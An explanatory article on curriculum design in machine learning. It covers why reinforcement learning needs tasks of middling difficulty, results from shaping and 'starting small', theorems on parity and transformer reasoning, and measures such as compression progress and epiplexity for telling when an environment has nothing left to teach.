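# Curriculum design and staged learning in self-improving AI systems

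## What a curriculum is, and why a learner might need one

In machine learning, a curriculum is a rule for which examples or tasks a learner trains on at each point in training. A person can fix the rule in advance, like a school syllabus, an algorithm can adapt it to the learner's progress, or the learner can write its own tasks. The idea comes from teaching and animal training, which rarely begin with the hardest material. Neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, usually train on examples in random order, and researchers have disagreed for decades about whether any other order helps. The question has become more pressing now that language models produce part of their own training material, because some rule must determine what they practise next. Two questions recur in the research: how staged training affects a system's growth, and how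 to tell when a system has nothing more to learn from an environment.

### Examples and rewards

A network can learn from examples that pair an input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the word "cat", or the start of a sentence with its next word. The network makes a prediction, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Because the answer is included, the network can learn something from almost any example, even one far beyond its present ability.

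In reinforcement learning, the learner makes attempts without being shown the answer. Each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and the algorithm makes the choices that led to high-scoring attempts more likely and other choices less likely. The learner is like a student who is trying to find a proof and is told only whether each attempt is right or wrong. If every attempt is wrong, the student learns nothing about what a right one looks like. A poor choice of tasks can therefore stop reinforcement learning altogether, whereas a poor order of examples with answers mostly slows learning.

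### Difficulty, pace and three uses of one word

Every curriculum needs a measure of difficulty and a pace. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) defines both precisely. A scoring function assigns each example a number, higher for harder examples. A pacing function g(t) limits the learner at step t to the g(t) easiest examples. The score can be almost anything that tracks difficulty, such as the amount of noise in an image, the rarity of the words in a sentence, the error of a network that has already trained on the data, or the fraction of the learner's own attempts that succeed (the success rate, p). Staged learning is a curriculum whose pace moves in jumps, with distinct phases that each have their own data or tasks and build on the phases before.

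People use the word "curriculum" for three different activities. One is reordering a fixed set of data. The learner eventually sees the same examples whatever the order.

Another way to build a curriculum is to choose tasks from a pool, where some tasks may come up often and others never. In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves and colleagues (2017) had an algorithm choose tasks using signals of learning progress, such as how fast prediction accuracy was rising. In some cases, this halved the time a network needed to reach a satisfactory level of performance.

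The last activity is generating new tasks. The supply can in principle keep up with the learner, but nobody has checked beforehand that the tasks are solvable or worth solving. Evidence about one of these activities does not carry over to the others. For instance, a finding that the order of a fixed set of photographs hardly matters has little bearing on whether a system gains from tasks generated during training.

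### Self-improving systems

A self-improving system uses its own outputs, whether data, tasks, feedback or code, in the next round of its improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, argues that "better" has no meaning in this loop until an evaluator defines it. The survey distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement. Nearly all the work it covers is bounded.

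The version of the loop that matters most for curricula has three roles. A proposer, also called the challenger, conjecturer, questioner or teacher, writes tasks. A solver, also called the student or reasoner, attempts them and trains on the results. A verifier decides whether each attempt succeeded. The proposer and solver may be two copies of one language model. The verifier may be a proof checker, a suite of tests for a computer program, or just a vote among the solver's own answers, and these differ considerably in reliability. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for evaluators with guarantees of soundness and call the rest judges, but other papers often use the word for a majority vote too.

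### Why some tasks teach nothing

Suppose the solver makes G attempts at one task, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. In a common family of methods, of which group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the best known, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt. The difference, called the advantage, determines how much the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that attempt.

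If k of the G attempts succeed, the average reward is k/G, so each successful attempt has advantage 1 − k/G and each failed one has −k/G. Every advantage is therefore zero when all attempts succeed (1 − 1) or all fail (0 − 0). In both cases the weights do not change, and the computation used for the attempts is wasted.

Between these extremes, the average squared advantage within a group is (k/G)(1 − k/G). Its average over many groups at success rate p is (1 − 1/G) · p(1 − p). For a fixed group size, the strength of the signal is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), the learnability score. This score is zero when the learner always or never succeeds and peaks at 1/4 when the learner succeeds half the time.

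The same factor turns up without any groups. Let g₊ be the average direction in which the weights must move to make a successful attempt more likely, and g₋ the same for a failed attempt. The slope of the success rate with respect to the weights is p·g₊. Since the probabilities of all possible attempts always add up to one, p·g₊ + (1 − p)·g₋ = 0, and substitution gives

slope of p = p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋).

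The second bracket matters as much as the first. If the task is to predict a fair coin toss, p is 0.5 and the learnability score is at its maximum, but successful and failed attempts do not differ in any way the learner could use. So g₊ equals g₋ and there is nothing to learn. A middling success rate is necessary for a strong signal of this kind, but does not guarantee one.

If a learner makes eight independent attempts at a task, each with probability p of success, the chance of at least one success and at least one failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. The signal fades as p approaches 0 or 1, because this chance falls toward zero.

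| Success rate p | Learnability score p(1 − p) | Chance of a mixed result in eight attempts | Average number of groups per mixed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 57% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.8% | 125 |

The figures are symmetrical, so a task the learner solves 99% of the time is as unproductive as one it solves 1% of the time. The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. Every group that mixes successes and failures then counts about equally, so the chance of getting such a group matters more than the score p(1 − p).

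At p = 0.001, a solver working in groups of eight makes about a thousand attempts for each mixed group, meaning one that contains both successes and failures and so changes the weights. If practice on an easier task raises p on the hard one to 0.1, mixed groups become about 70 times more frequent. An easier task that makes a harder one learnable is called a stepping stone, and this arithmetic is the simplest reason to expect that a learner trained on reward might need a curriculum. Some learners may not need one, because partial credit or a worked solution gives them something to learn from even when they never fully succeed. Making more attempts can also substitute for a curriculum. A single group of 1,000 attempts at p = 0.001 has a 63% chance of being mixed, though it takes 125 times as many attempts as a group of eight. Extra attempts can help unless p is exactly 0.

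### From pigeons to neural networks

Animal trainers faced this problem long before anyone wrote it as a formula. *The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001) describes how the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two graduate students taught a pigeon to bowl in 1943. They rewarded successive approximations to the final act, a method Skinner later named shaping.

Skinner's chapter *Shaping and Maintaining Operant Behavior*, from the 1953 book *Science and Human Behavior*, describes how to train a pigeon to peck a spot on a wall. The trainer first gives food when the bird turns slightly towards the spot, then only when it moves that way. Next the trainer rewards positions closer and closer to the spot, then only a forward movement of the head, and finally only contact with the beak. Waiting for a complete peck might take days or weeks, but shaping usually takes two or three minutes with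 a hungry bird that knows the apparatus. Skinner remarked that the probability of the final response may be zero at the start. Shaping can still work because at each stage the trainer rewards something the bird already does now and then, and stops rewarding what it does all the time.

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, tested whether networks need similar treatment. He trained a small recurrent network, one that feeds its internal state back in as a memory, to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. The language had agreement between nouns and verbs and allowed relative clauses inside relative clauses ("dogs see boys who cats who mary feeds chase"). The network failed when it trained on the full language from the start. It succeeded, and handled new sentences as well, when Elman staged the input in five phases of 10,000 sentences, with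 the share of complex sentences rising from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and finally 100%.

In a further simulation, Elman gave the network the full language throughout but expanded its memory in stages. At first the network lost its internal state after every third or fourth word, and later phases lengthened this interval until the interruptions stopped. The first phase took 12 passes through the data, compared with five when the input was staged, but the outcome was just as good. Elman drew a bold conclusion about child development, that a long period of limited capacity may be what makes some learning possible, and called this idea "starting small".

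Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not reproduce this result using almost the same grammar and the same kind of network. They compared staged training with training on the complex corpus from the start, running each regimen twenty times on each of six versions of the language. Staged training did not do better on any version, and it was especially harmful on the purely syntactic one, which was the closest to Elman's. They then looked for conditions that would favour starting small and found one, in which the language had no dependencies between main and embedded clauses and the training corpus contained only complex sentences.

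The most telling comparison used settings close to Elman's own. Starting with the full language still gave a lower squared error than staging, 0.088 against 0.107, but both errors were some twenty times higher than the 0.0042 that Rohde and Plaut obtained with their preferred settings. It is therefore likely that Elman's network failed on the full language because of how he had tuned its training, and that staging partly made up for a poor choice of settings. *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999), a longer treatment, also tested limited memory and found that both simplified input and limited memory hindered learning as the languages became more like English. Rohde and Plaut argued that this happens because such networks learn short-range regularities first and build towards longer ones without help.

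*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) introduced the name "curriculum learning" and a formal definition. P(z) is the mix of examples the learner should finally master. At stage λ, which runs from 0 to 1, each example z has a weight W(z) between 0 and 1, and the learner draws examples in proportion to W(z)P(z). The sequence is a curriculum if the variety (entropy) of this weighted mix keeps rising, no example's weight ever falls, and all weights end at 1. This definition is much narrower than later usage. It excludes Elman's regimen, because the last phase dropped the simple sentences, and any method that retires tasks the learner has mastered.

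Bengio and colleagues trained a network to sort small images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The curriculum began with only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full variety. Over 20 random starts for each switch time, the best results came from spending half of the 256 permitted passes on the easy shapes. To test whether the staged network did better simply because it had seen more examples, they also trained a network on both sets mixed together, and it did significantly worse. The gain on text was slight. A model trained on Wikipedia with a vocabulary that grew from 5,000 to 20,000 words gave the correct next word an average log-rank of 2.78, against 2.83 without staging (lower is better).

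They set the pace by hand throughout and saw this as a weakness. They suggested that a learner would do better to concentrate on examples near the frontier of its abilities, hard enough to improve it but easy enough that a small change would let it capture them. Methods that select tasks by success rate turn this suggestion into a numerical criterion.

### What different kinds of evidence can support

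The dispute over starting small lasted so long partly because the parties had different kinds of evidence. Work on self-improving systems also relies on different kinds of evidence.

A theorem about a simple model can show exactly why the order of training examples matters. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) derives exact learning curves for a one-layer network that must find a few informative features among many noisy ones. The curves show which property of the task makes order matter, free of chance variation between training runs. The assumptions behind the equations fail in networks with many layers, so the curves can't be used to predict the size of the effect there.

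An experiment can establish a cause if it varies only one thing. The usual curriculum varies two, since the training set grows while the examples get harder. Wu and colleagues therefore added a control in which the set grows on the same schedule but the examples enter in random order. If the control network gains just as much, the gain did not come from ordering the examples by difficulty. Even a clean experiment's result holds only for its own data and settings. Elman reproduced both the failure and the success with several architectures and learning parameters, but other settings still reversed the result.

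A demonstration without a control can show that something is possible, but not what caused it. In 1952 the magazine *LOOK* challenged Skinner to train a dog in front of a camera. He used shaping, and within twenty minutes a Dalmatian named Agnes was running up a wall. Peterson points out that Dalmatians are notorious jumpers, and that the stripes Skinner had taped to the wall to measure the jumps probably gave the dog targets. Skinner didn't test a second dog without shaping, so nobody can say how much it contributed. Similarly, many reports of self-improving systems show that a system improved with a curriculum but don't compare it with one that had none.

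Long runs are the only way to find out whether gains last, level off in a plateau (a halt in improvement under continued training) or end in a collapse (a fall below an earlier peak). In the Wikipedia experiment by Bengio and colleagues, the staged model was behind for roughly the first billion updates and then pulled ahead, so anyone who had stopped earlier would have concluded that the curriculum hurt performance. But long runs are expensive, so there is often just one, with several parts of the system changing at once. A plateau is also hard to interpret, because the tasks may contain nothing new to learn or the training method may no longer be able to use them.

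## What mathematics shows about the order of examples

Proofs about the order of training examples exist only for learners simple enough to analyze one update at a time, so how far each proof applies to large networks depends on its assumptions.

### Linear regression

In linear regression, the learner predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018), in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, analysed such a learner as it trains on one example at a time. They measured the difficulty of an example by its error under the best possible weights, whatever the learner's present weights are. Let Ψ be the size of that error, λ the distance from the present weights to the best ones, and η the step size. One update then reduces the squared distance, on average, by

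4ηλ²A − 4η²λ²B − 4η²Ψ²C,

where A, B and C are positive averages that depend on the inputs. Difficulty enters only through the last term, which is always a loss, so the learner makes faster progress on easier examples.

In the simplest case, the single input always equals 1, so A, B and C also equal 1. With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, the expected reduction is 0.36 − 0.04Ψ². This is 0.36 for an example that the best weights predict perfectly (Ψ = 0), 0.32 for one with Ψ = 1, and 0 for one with Ψ = 3.

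In this model, if even the best weights predict an example badly, its label is noisy. The proof also assumes that errors fall equally often on either side of the right answer, so easy and hard examples eventually lead to the same weights. Weinshall and colleagues therefore proved that a model learns faster from clean data than from noisy data. Their formula gives no reason to move on to hard examples. For a large network, hard examples usually contain something the easy ones lack, such as a longer chain of reasoning, in which case the assumption about errors fails.

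They also proved that, among equally difficult examples and with small steps, progress is faster on those the learner currently gets most wrong. This reconciles the advice to start with easy material with the advice to practise one's mistakes. But measuring difficulty this way requires the best weights, which nobody knows in advance. A practical system can measure only its current error, and a large error may come from either a useful example or a noisy one.

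### A teacher that ignores half its inputs

In the model of Saglietti and colleagues, the labels are always right, and irrelevant inputs make some examples harder than others. A fixed "teacher" network labels each example using only half of the inputs, and a one-layer "student" network trains on these labels. In easy examples the irrelevant inputs are all zero, and in hard ones they vary as much as the relevant inputs do. Saglietti and colleagues compared training on easy examples first, on hard examples first and in shuffled order.

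The student first used each example only once, and the learning rate and other settings were tuned separately for each order. Easy-first training always beat shuffled training on hard test examples, but only modestly. Hard-first training also beat shuffling under some conditions, and it beat easy-first training when data were scarce and few examples were easy. A possible reason is that clutter in the hard examples disrupts learning whenever they appear, so the student makes better use of the clean, easy ones if they come last. Hard-first training also did best when the student's starting weights were large, so a researcher who had set them badly could have drawn the opposite conclusion about order. Overall, starting with easy examples made learning faster but hardly changed the final result.

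The outcome is different if the student trains on each stage until its loss reaches a minimum. The loss in this model is convex, with a single minimum whose position depends only on the data in use. After training on the hard examples, the student therefore ends up with the same weights whether or not it trained on the easy ones first.

Saglietti and colleagues restored the benefit by adding a penalty to the second stage, (γ/2)‖w₂ − w₁‖², which pulls the new weights w₂ toward the weights w₁ from the end of the first stage. When the penalty's strength γ was tuned, easy-first training gave better final accuracy than training on everything at once, and hard-first training nearly always fell between the two. The gain was largest when few inputs were relevant and the share of easy examples roughly matched the share of relevant inputs. When more than half of the inputs were relevant, splitting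 the data into two stages could hurt accuracy more than it helped.

A large network's loss has many minima, so an early stage of training can in principle determine which one the network reaches. Whether this happens in practice is a question for experiments, and Saglietti and colleagues found no clear sign of it in those they reviewed. Their model shows that an early stage can speed up learning without having a lasting effect on the network.

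### Parity functions

The clearest proved advantage for a curriculum is in learning parity. The input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them, which the learner has to identify. Suppose d is 100, k is 5, and every bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1. No single bit correlates with the label, because multiplying the label by one of the relevant bits cancels that bit and leaves the product of the other four, which averages zero. Even a guess that includes four of the five relevant bits correlates no better with the label than a completely wrong one. A learner that improves by small corrections therefore gets no signal that it is getting closer, and there are about 75 million possible sets of five bits.

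Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, showed how biased inputs get around this. Suppose that each bit is +1 95% of the time, so that its mean is 0.9. The label then has mean 0.9⁵. For a relevant bit, the product of bit and label averages 0.9⁴, so their covariance is

0.9⁴ − 0.9 × 0.9⁵ = 0.9⁴ − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.125.

An irrelevant bit is independent of the label, so its covariance with the label is 0. With 1,000 examples, the random error in each estimate is only about 0.01, so the learner can easily identify the five relevant bits by comparing 100 numbers instead of searching through 75 million sets.

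In the biased stage, the network can learn which bits matter but not the whole function, because strings with about as many −1s as +1s almost never occur and it can fit the biased data while getting those strings wrong. The curriculum therefore ends with uniform inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel tried this on a product of 20 bits hidden among 100. The error on uniform inputs stayed at 50%, the level of guessing, throughout the biased stage and dropped quickly to zero after the switch, so tests on the final task alone would have shown no progress until then. The staged network needed 16,000 passes, while a network trained on uniform inputs from the start was still at 50% error after 25,000.

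Cornacchia and Mossel proved that, with a curriculum, the computation needed to learn the parity of k out of d input bits grows as a fixed power of d, however large k is. Without a curriculum, the power grows with k for gradient methods of limited precision. Their proof assumes that the network is trained one layer at a time from specially chosen starting weights, and that the teacher can provide labelled examples with any bias. The difficulty of learning parity without a curriculum is specific to gradient-based learning, because Gaussian elimination, an algebraic method, can solve parity from about d examples.

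In that comparison, the staged learner has data that the other learner lacks. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) removed this advantage by giving both learners the same data set, in which a small share of the strings are biased. The staged learner trains first on the biased strings, which anyone can pick out by counting the −1s.

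The worked example shows why order still matters. If 1% of the strings are biased and the learner shuffles them with the rest, the gap in covariance between relevant and irrelevant bits shrinks from 0.125 to 0.00125. Detecting a signal 100 times weaker takes at least 10,000 times as many examples. Picking out the biased strings first takes only 100 times as many, because one string in 100 is biased.

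Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with this curriculum learns parity in a number of steps roughly proportional to d. On shuffled data, no fully connected network of similar size can do so in that many steps when k is 6 or more. This is a rare theorem in which order alone makes the difference, but its conditions are extreme. The share of biased strings must be smaller than 1/d³ and the batches must be very large, so the data set must grow at least as fast as d¹⁰. The impossibility result also covers only training with added noise, because nobody knows how to prove such limits for ordinary gradient training.

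Abbe and colleagues' experiments used more realistic settings and still found a gap between training with and without staging. For a product of 5 bits among 100, staging reduced the number of examples most when 1% of the strings were biased, but it increased the number of steps when half were. It also hardly helped with a function that added a product of two bits to a product of six. The researchers suggested that their curriculum mainly helps a network learn the simplest part of such a sum.

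An easy first stage can even lead a model to learn the wrong bits. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed functions, called Hamming mixtures, that equal the parity of one set of bits when the string contains few +1s and the parity of a different set otherwise. A first stage of strings with few +1s reveals only the first set, which is useless on typical uniform strings. They proved that any curriculum with a limited number of stages fails on some function of this kind, and conjectured that a gradual shift from biased to uniform inputs would succeed.

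Parity is hard to learn because it offers no partial credit. Ordinary text offers plenty, since a model that has learned only which words are common already predicts better than chance. Much reinforcement learning is closer to parity, because a verifier marks a long proof or program only as right or wrong.

### Reinforcement learning and transformers

Recent theorems cover transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The largest proved gain comes from *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The problem it studies takes k steps of reasoning, plus a decision to stop. At each step the untrained model picks each of roughly d options with equal probability, so its chance of getting the whole chain right is about 1/dᵏ⁺¹.

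If the model receives a reward only for the final answer, a correct first choice raises the expected reward by about 1/dᵏ⁺¹, because the later choices will almost certainly be wrong. The number of attempts needed to detect a difference grows as the inverse square of that difference, so the model needs at least about d²ᵏ⁺² attempts. If the model instead learns one step per stage, each correct choice raises the reward by about 1/d. Each stage then needs about d² attempts, and all k + 1 stages together need about (k + 1)d², which grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially.

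Bu and colleagues proved these bounds for two curricula. One lengthens the reasoning step by step, and the other supplies most of a correct solution as a hint and gradually withdraws it. In a simulation where the target was the product of three out of eight bits, both curricula succeeded after 76 samples, while direct training took 1,600,076.

A success rate near 0.5 does not guarantee a strong signal in a parity task, just as it doesn't in predicting a coin toss. A model that picks the wrong bits still gets the right parity half the time, so its early successes give almost no information about which bits are right.

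The theorem depends on strong assumptions: the model already performs each single step perfectly, training changes only part of the attention mechanism, and each stage consists of one large update. Unlike the direct learner, the staged learner also gets a reward for correct intermediate results, so the theorem does not separate the effect of staging from the effect of extra feedback. A pretrained language model may well be able to perform the single steps, but it does not choose evenly among options, and most real problems have neither a verifier for every intermediate step nor a worked solution to split into hints.

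Other proofs distinguish the benefit of easy examples from the benefit of their order. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a task that chains k look-ups. Each look-up combines a fact in the input with one the model must have memorised, as when someone works out the day of a player's match from the player's position and the fixture list. When the training data contain only full-length chains and their correct answers, the number of examples or computations needed grows exponentially with k for a broad class of methods, including most gradient training. A curriculum of chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on reduces this to a fixed power of k and of the number of items.

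Wang and colleagues then proved the same guarantee for training on all the lengths at once. Each layer of their transformer builds on the one below and receives almost no useful signal until the lower layer has learned its part, so the layers learn in order even though the examples come in no order. The proof assumes that part of each layer is fixed in advance and that training takes very large steps, but an ordinary small transformer behaved similarly. It learned chains of length 4 from a mixture of lengths 1, 2 and 4, and failed when it trained on length 4 alone.

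This is consistent with the parity theorem of Abbe and colleagues. Wang and colleagues gave every length equal weight, whereas easy examples were so rare in the parity data that their signal was lost when the data was shuffled. Together, the two results suggest that a learner needs enough easy examples, and that order matters most when these are scarce.

The same pattern appears when the only feedback is a reward for the final answer. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) gave a model two separate chains of points and a starting point on one of them, and rewarded it for naming the end of that chain. If enough training examples start near the end, the model learns in polynomial time to move along the chain point by point, and it can then handle longer distances than it trained on. If such examples become too rare, the model's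 behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training. The proof covers a simplified one-layer transformer, and it places a condition on the mix of examples but not on their order.

The spacing between difficulty levels also matters. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning on a mixture of problems that require different numbers of steps. Problems beyond a critical length give an untrained model an exponentially small learning signal. Including shorter problems lets the model overcome this barrier, because progress on one length makes the next learnable.

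If each problem length in the training data is only a modest multiple of the previous one, the model progresses smoothly from one to the next. If the multiple is large, progress stops for a long time and then resumes with a sudden jump. Huang and colleagues called the smooth progression an implicit curriculum because nobody schedules it. They saw both patterns when they trained models on multiplication with different mixtures of digit lengths. A plateau may therefore mean that the next difficulty level is too far above the current one, even though the model could still learn from the tasks.

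The proof again assumes a one-layer transformer that already has the basic skill and must only learn to apply it repeatedly. That is a fair simplification of a pretrained model practising longer problems. The condition on spacing is harder to apply to real training, because real problems differ in many ways besides length and nobody can say in advance how large a gap is too large.

### Interference between easy and hard problems

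These theorems mostly treat easy practice as help for harder work, but harder practice can also damage what the learner has already mastered. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, analysed this with a calculation that applies to networks of any size. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on difficulty level i, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. A small training step on level j, with learning rate η, changes the loss on level i by approximately −η gᵢ·gⱼ. Practice on one level therefore helps the other when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, which makes the dot product positive, and harms it when they point in opposing directions.

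To compare levels, Ding and Ye divided gᵢ·gⱼ by gᵢ·gᵢ, the effect of practising level i directly. They called this ratio Relative Transfer. A ratio of 0.3 means that a step on level j helps level i 30% as much as a step on level i would.

They then fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion weights on examples with answers, using several schedules with the same amount of training. One schedule went from easy to hard, and another did the same but drew half of each stage's examples at random from all levels. The scores were as follows:

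| Task | Easy to hard | Easy to hard, half random | Random order | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0.205 | 0.190 | 0.164 | 0.231 |
| iGSM (mathematics) | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.353 | 0.428 |
| KodCode (programming) | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.607 | 0.619 |

On Sudoku, practice on the hardest puzzles also strongly improved performance on easier ones, so the model could end training on hard puzzles alone without losing earlier skills. Transfer was much weaker on the other two tasks, where strict easy-to-hard training did worst. The adaptive schedule, which measures Relative Transfer during training and returns to the levels that benefit least from current practice, scored highest on all three tasks.

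Weak transfer explains why the strict curriculum failed on both mathematics and programming, but not why the best fixed schedule was partial mixing on one and random order on the other. The formula also describes only a single small step, and the gradients change during training, so it cannot prove which schedule will work best over a whole run. Its advantage over the theorems is that researchers can measure the quantity in a large network while it trains, without assuming that the network is simple or that its loss has only one valley.

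## How to tell when an environment has nothing left to teach

An environment is exhausted for a given learner when no amount of further training in it, under any schedule of tasks, can improve the learner. Exhaustion is hard to recognise because scores also stop rising when a learner is stuck but could still improve. The difference is whether any learnable structure remains, meaning regularities that this particular learner can still absorb within its limits of size and computation. Researchers have proposed several measures of this remaining structure, many of them originally as rewards for artificial curiosity.

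### From novelty to compression progress

The simplest measure is novelty. The system counts how often it has met each situation and favours the rare ones. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) points out two faults in this method. If the learner can visit every situation many times, it ends up visiting them all equally often and stops learning. If there are too many situations to visit, the result depends on which ones the designer treats as the same. For example, a robot's camera hardly ever records the same image twice, so almost every image counts as new until the designer decides which differences to ignore.

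Prediction-error methods replace the counts with a model that predicts what the learner will observe next. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes Schmidhuber's 1990 design, which rewarded the learner in proportion to the model's error, on the assumption that a large error left room for improvement. This assumption fails for random static on a television screen, which is unpredictable, so the error never shrinks. A learner that seeks out errors will therefore watch static indefinitely, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Anything too complicated for the model to learn can trap the learner in the same way.

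Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy was to reward learning progress, meaning improvement in the model's predictions. Suppose an hour of practice leaves the error on static at 8 but reduces the error on an unfamiliar melody from 6 to 4. Static has the larger error, but learning progress is 0 on static and 2 on the melody. Once the learner has mastered the melody, progress there also drops to 0, and the learner has a reason to move on. A 1995 version measured information gain, which is how much an observation changes the probabilities in the learner's model. If the model already assigns a 100% chance to a coin being fair, each toss is still unpredictable, but the information gain is zero.

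Learning progress has its own weakness, because it counts memorising as progress. A network that stores its training examples one by one lowers its error without finding any pattern in them. Compression progress corrects this by adding the number of bits needed to describe the model to the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. The learner makes progress when this total falls. Storing a random 1,000-bit string adds about 1,000 bits to the model and removes about 1,000 from the description of the data, so the total hardly changes. In Schmidhuber's example, Newton's law of gravity takes a few symbols to write down and shortens the description of every falling apple, so the total falls.

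A falling training loss is weak evidence that a model still has more to learn from a data set. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes a language model that trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Its training loss kept falling, but after about one pass through the data, the model's growing complexity outweighed the gain from the lower loss.

A dark room and a screen of static both score zero on compression progress. The learner already compresses its view of the room about as well as possible, and it can never compress the static. But zero progress does not prove there is no pattern. The digits of π look random to a learner that predicts each one from the statistics of the last few, although a short program generates them all.

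Herrmann and Schmidhuber's main objection to learning progress, information gain and compression progress is that nobody can measure them until the learner has trained. A system choosing among a million possible tasks cannot train on each one to find out which are worthwhile.

### Products that stay novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if its products stay novel and learnable to an observer. The products might be successive versions of a game-playing program, and the observer a person or another program that tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after studying the first t. The system is novel if, for every t and T, some product after T has a larger expected error. It is learnable if studying more products always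 reduces the expected error on those still to come.

Two television sets illustrate why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first shows pure static. Once an observer has learned the statistics of the static, nothing on the screen is more surprising than what came before, so novelty ends. The second set keeps switching to a random new channel, each with its own arbitrary statistics. Every switch brings a surprise, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the output is not learnable.

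Whether an environment has anything left to teach depends on the observer. An oracle that already knows the perfect strategy for Go would never find a new version of a Go program novel. An average player would soon find successive versions novel, but they would eventually stop being learnable because the player could no longer work out how to improve by studying such unusual play.

If the learner itself is the observer, the end of novelty suggests that it can already predict everything predictable in what is coming, so it has nothing left to learn from the environment. If learnability ends instead, the learner is still surprised, but further study no longer helps. This may be because the environment is random or because the learner is limited, and the definition doesn't distinguish between these causes.

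Both conditions also refer to an endless future, so no finite record can confirm them. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow a system to be open-ended up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on tasks from a simulated world with 25 billion variants. Its behaviour was open-ended to a human observer for about a month, after which novelty began to level off. They attribute the levelling off to limits in both the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network, which shows how hard it is to separate the two causes in a real system.

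### Structure and apparent randomness

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the learner's limits into the measure itself. They consider programs that assign probabilities to the data X and run within a time limit T. Among these programs, they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this much computation can extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the amount that still looks random to such a learner.

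Suppose, for illustration, that a data set contains a million bits and that three programs can describe it:

| Program | Length of program | Bits left to encode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats everything as random | about 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Captures simple patterns, runs fast | 20,000 | 700,000 | 720,000 |
| Captures deeper patterns, runs slowly | 60,000 | 500,000 | 560,000 |

If the time limit rules out the slow program, the epiplexity is 20,000 bits and the other 700,000 look like noise. Once a small model has learned those 20,000 bits, it can learn nothing more from the data set. A larger model does more computation for each prediction, so it may be able to run the slow program. If it can, the epiplexity for that model is 60,000 bits, and it can keep learning from the same data set after the small model has stopped improving.

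Epiplexity is low both for data that are trivial to predict and for data that are too hard for the learner to predict. Finzi and colleagues showed this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces a regular pattern, the networks soon predicted almost perfectly and epiplexity was low. Under rule 30, which produces apparent chaos, the networks made no progress and epiplexity was also low. Under rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, the loss kept falling slowly and epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short, so the length of an environment's rules is a poor guide to how much a learner can get from it.

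Standard information theory cannot make this distinction because it assumes an observer with unlimited computation. For such an observer, chess contains no more information than its rules. Yet the chess program AlphaZero learned megabytes of strategy by playing against itself, without human games. A closed environment with simple rules can therefore keep teaching a learner with limited computation for a long time.

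The opposite case is a pseudorandom generator, a short program that turns a short secret seed into a long string of bits. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for any learner limited to a practical (polynomial) amount of computation, the output of a secure generator has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. A learner without the seed can learn practically nothing from such a string, even though a short program produced it.

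#### Estimating epiplexity

Nobody can search all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. The simpler method, prequential coding, adds up how far the loss at each point of training exceeds the final loss. Suppose a network trains on five blocks of 1,000 tokens, and its average loss on them is 6, 5, 4.5, 4.2 and 4 bits per token. These losses exceed the final one by 2, 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 bits per token, so the estimate is 3.7 × 1,000 = 3,700 bits. The estimate is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for a repeating string, because the loss falls almost at once.

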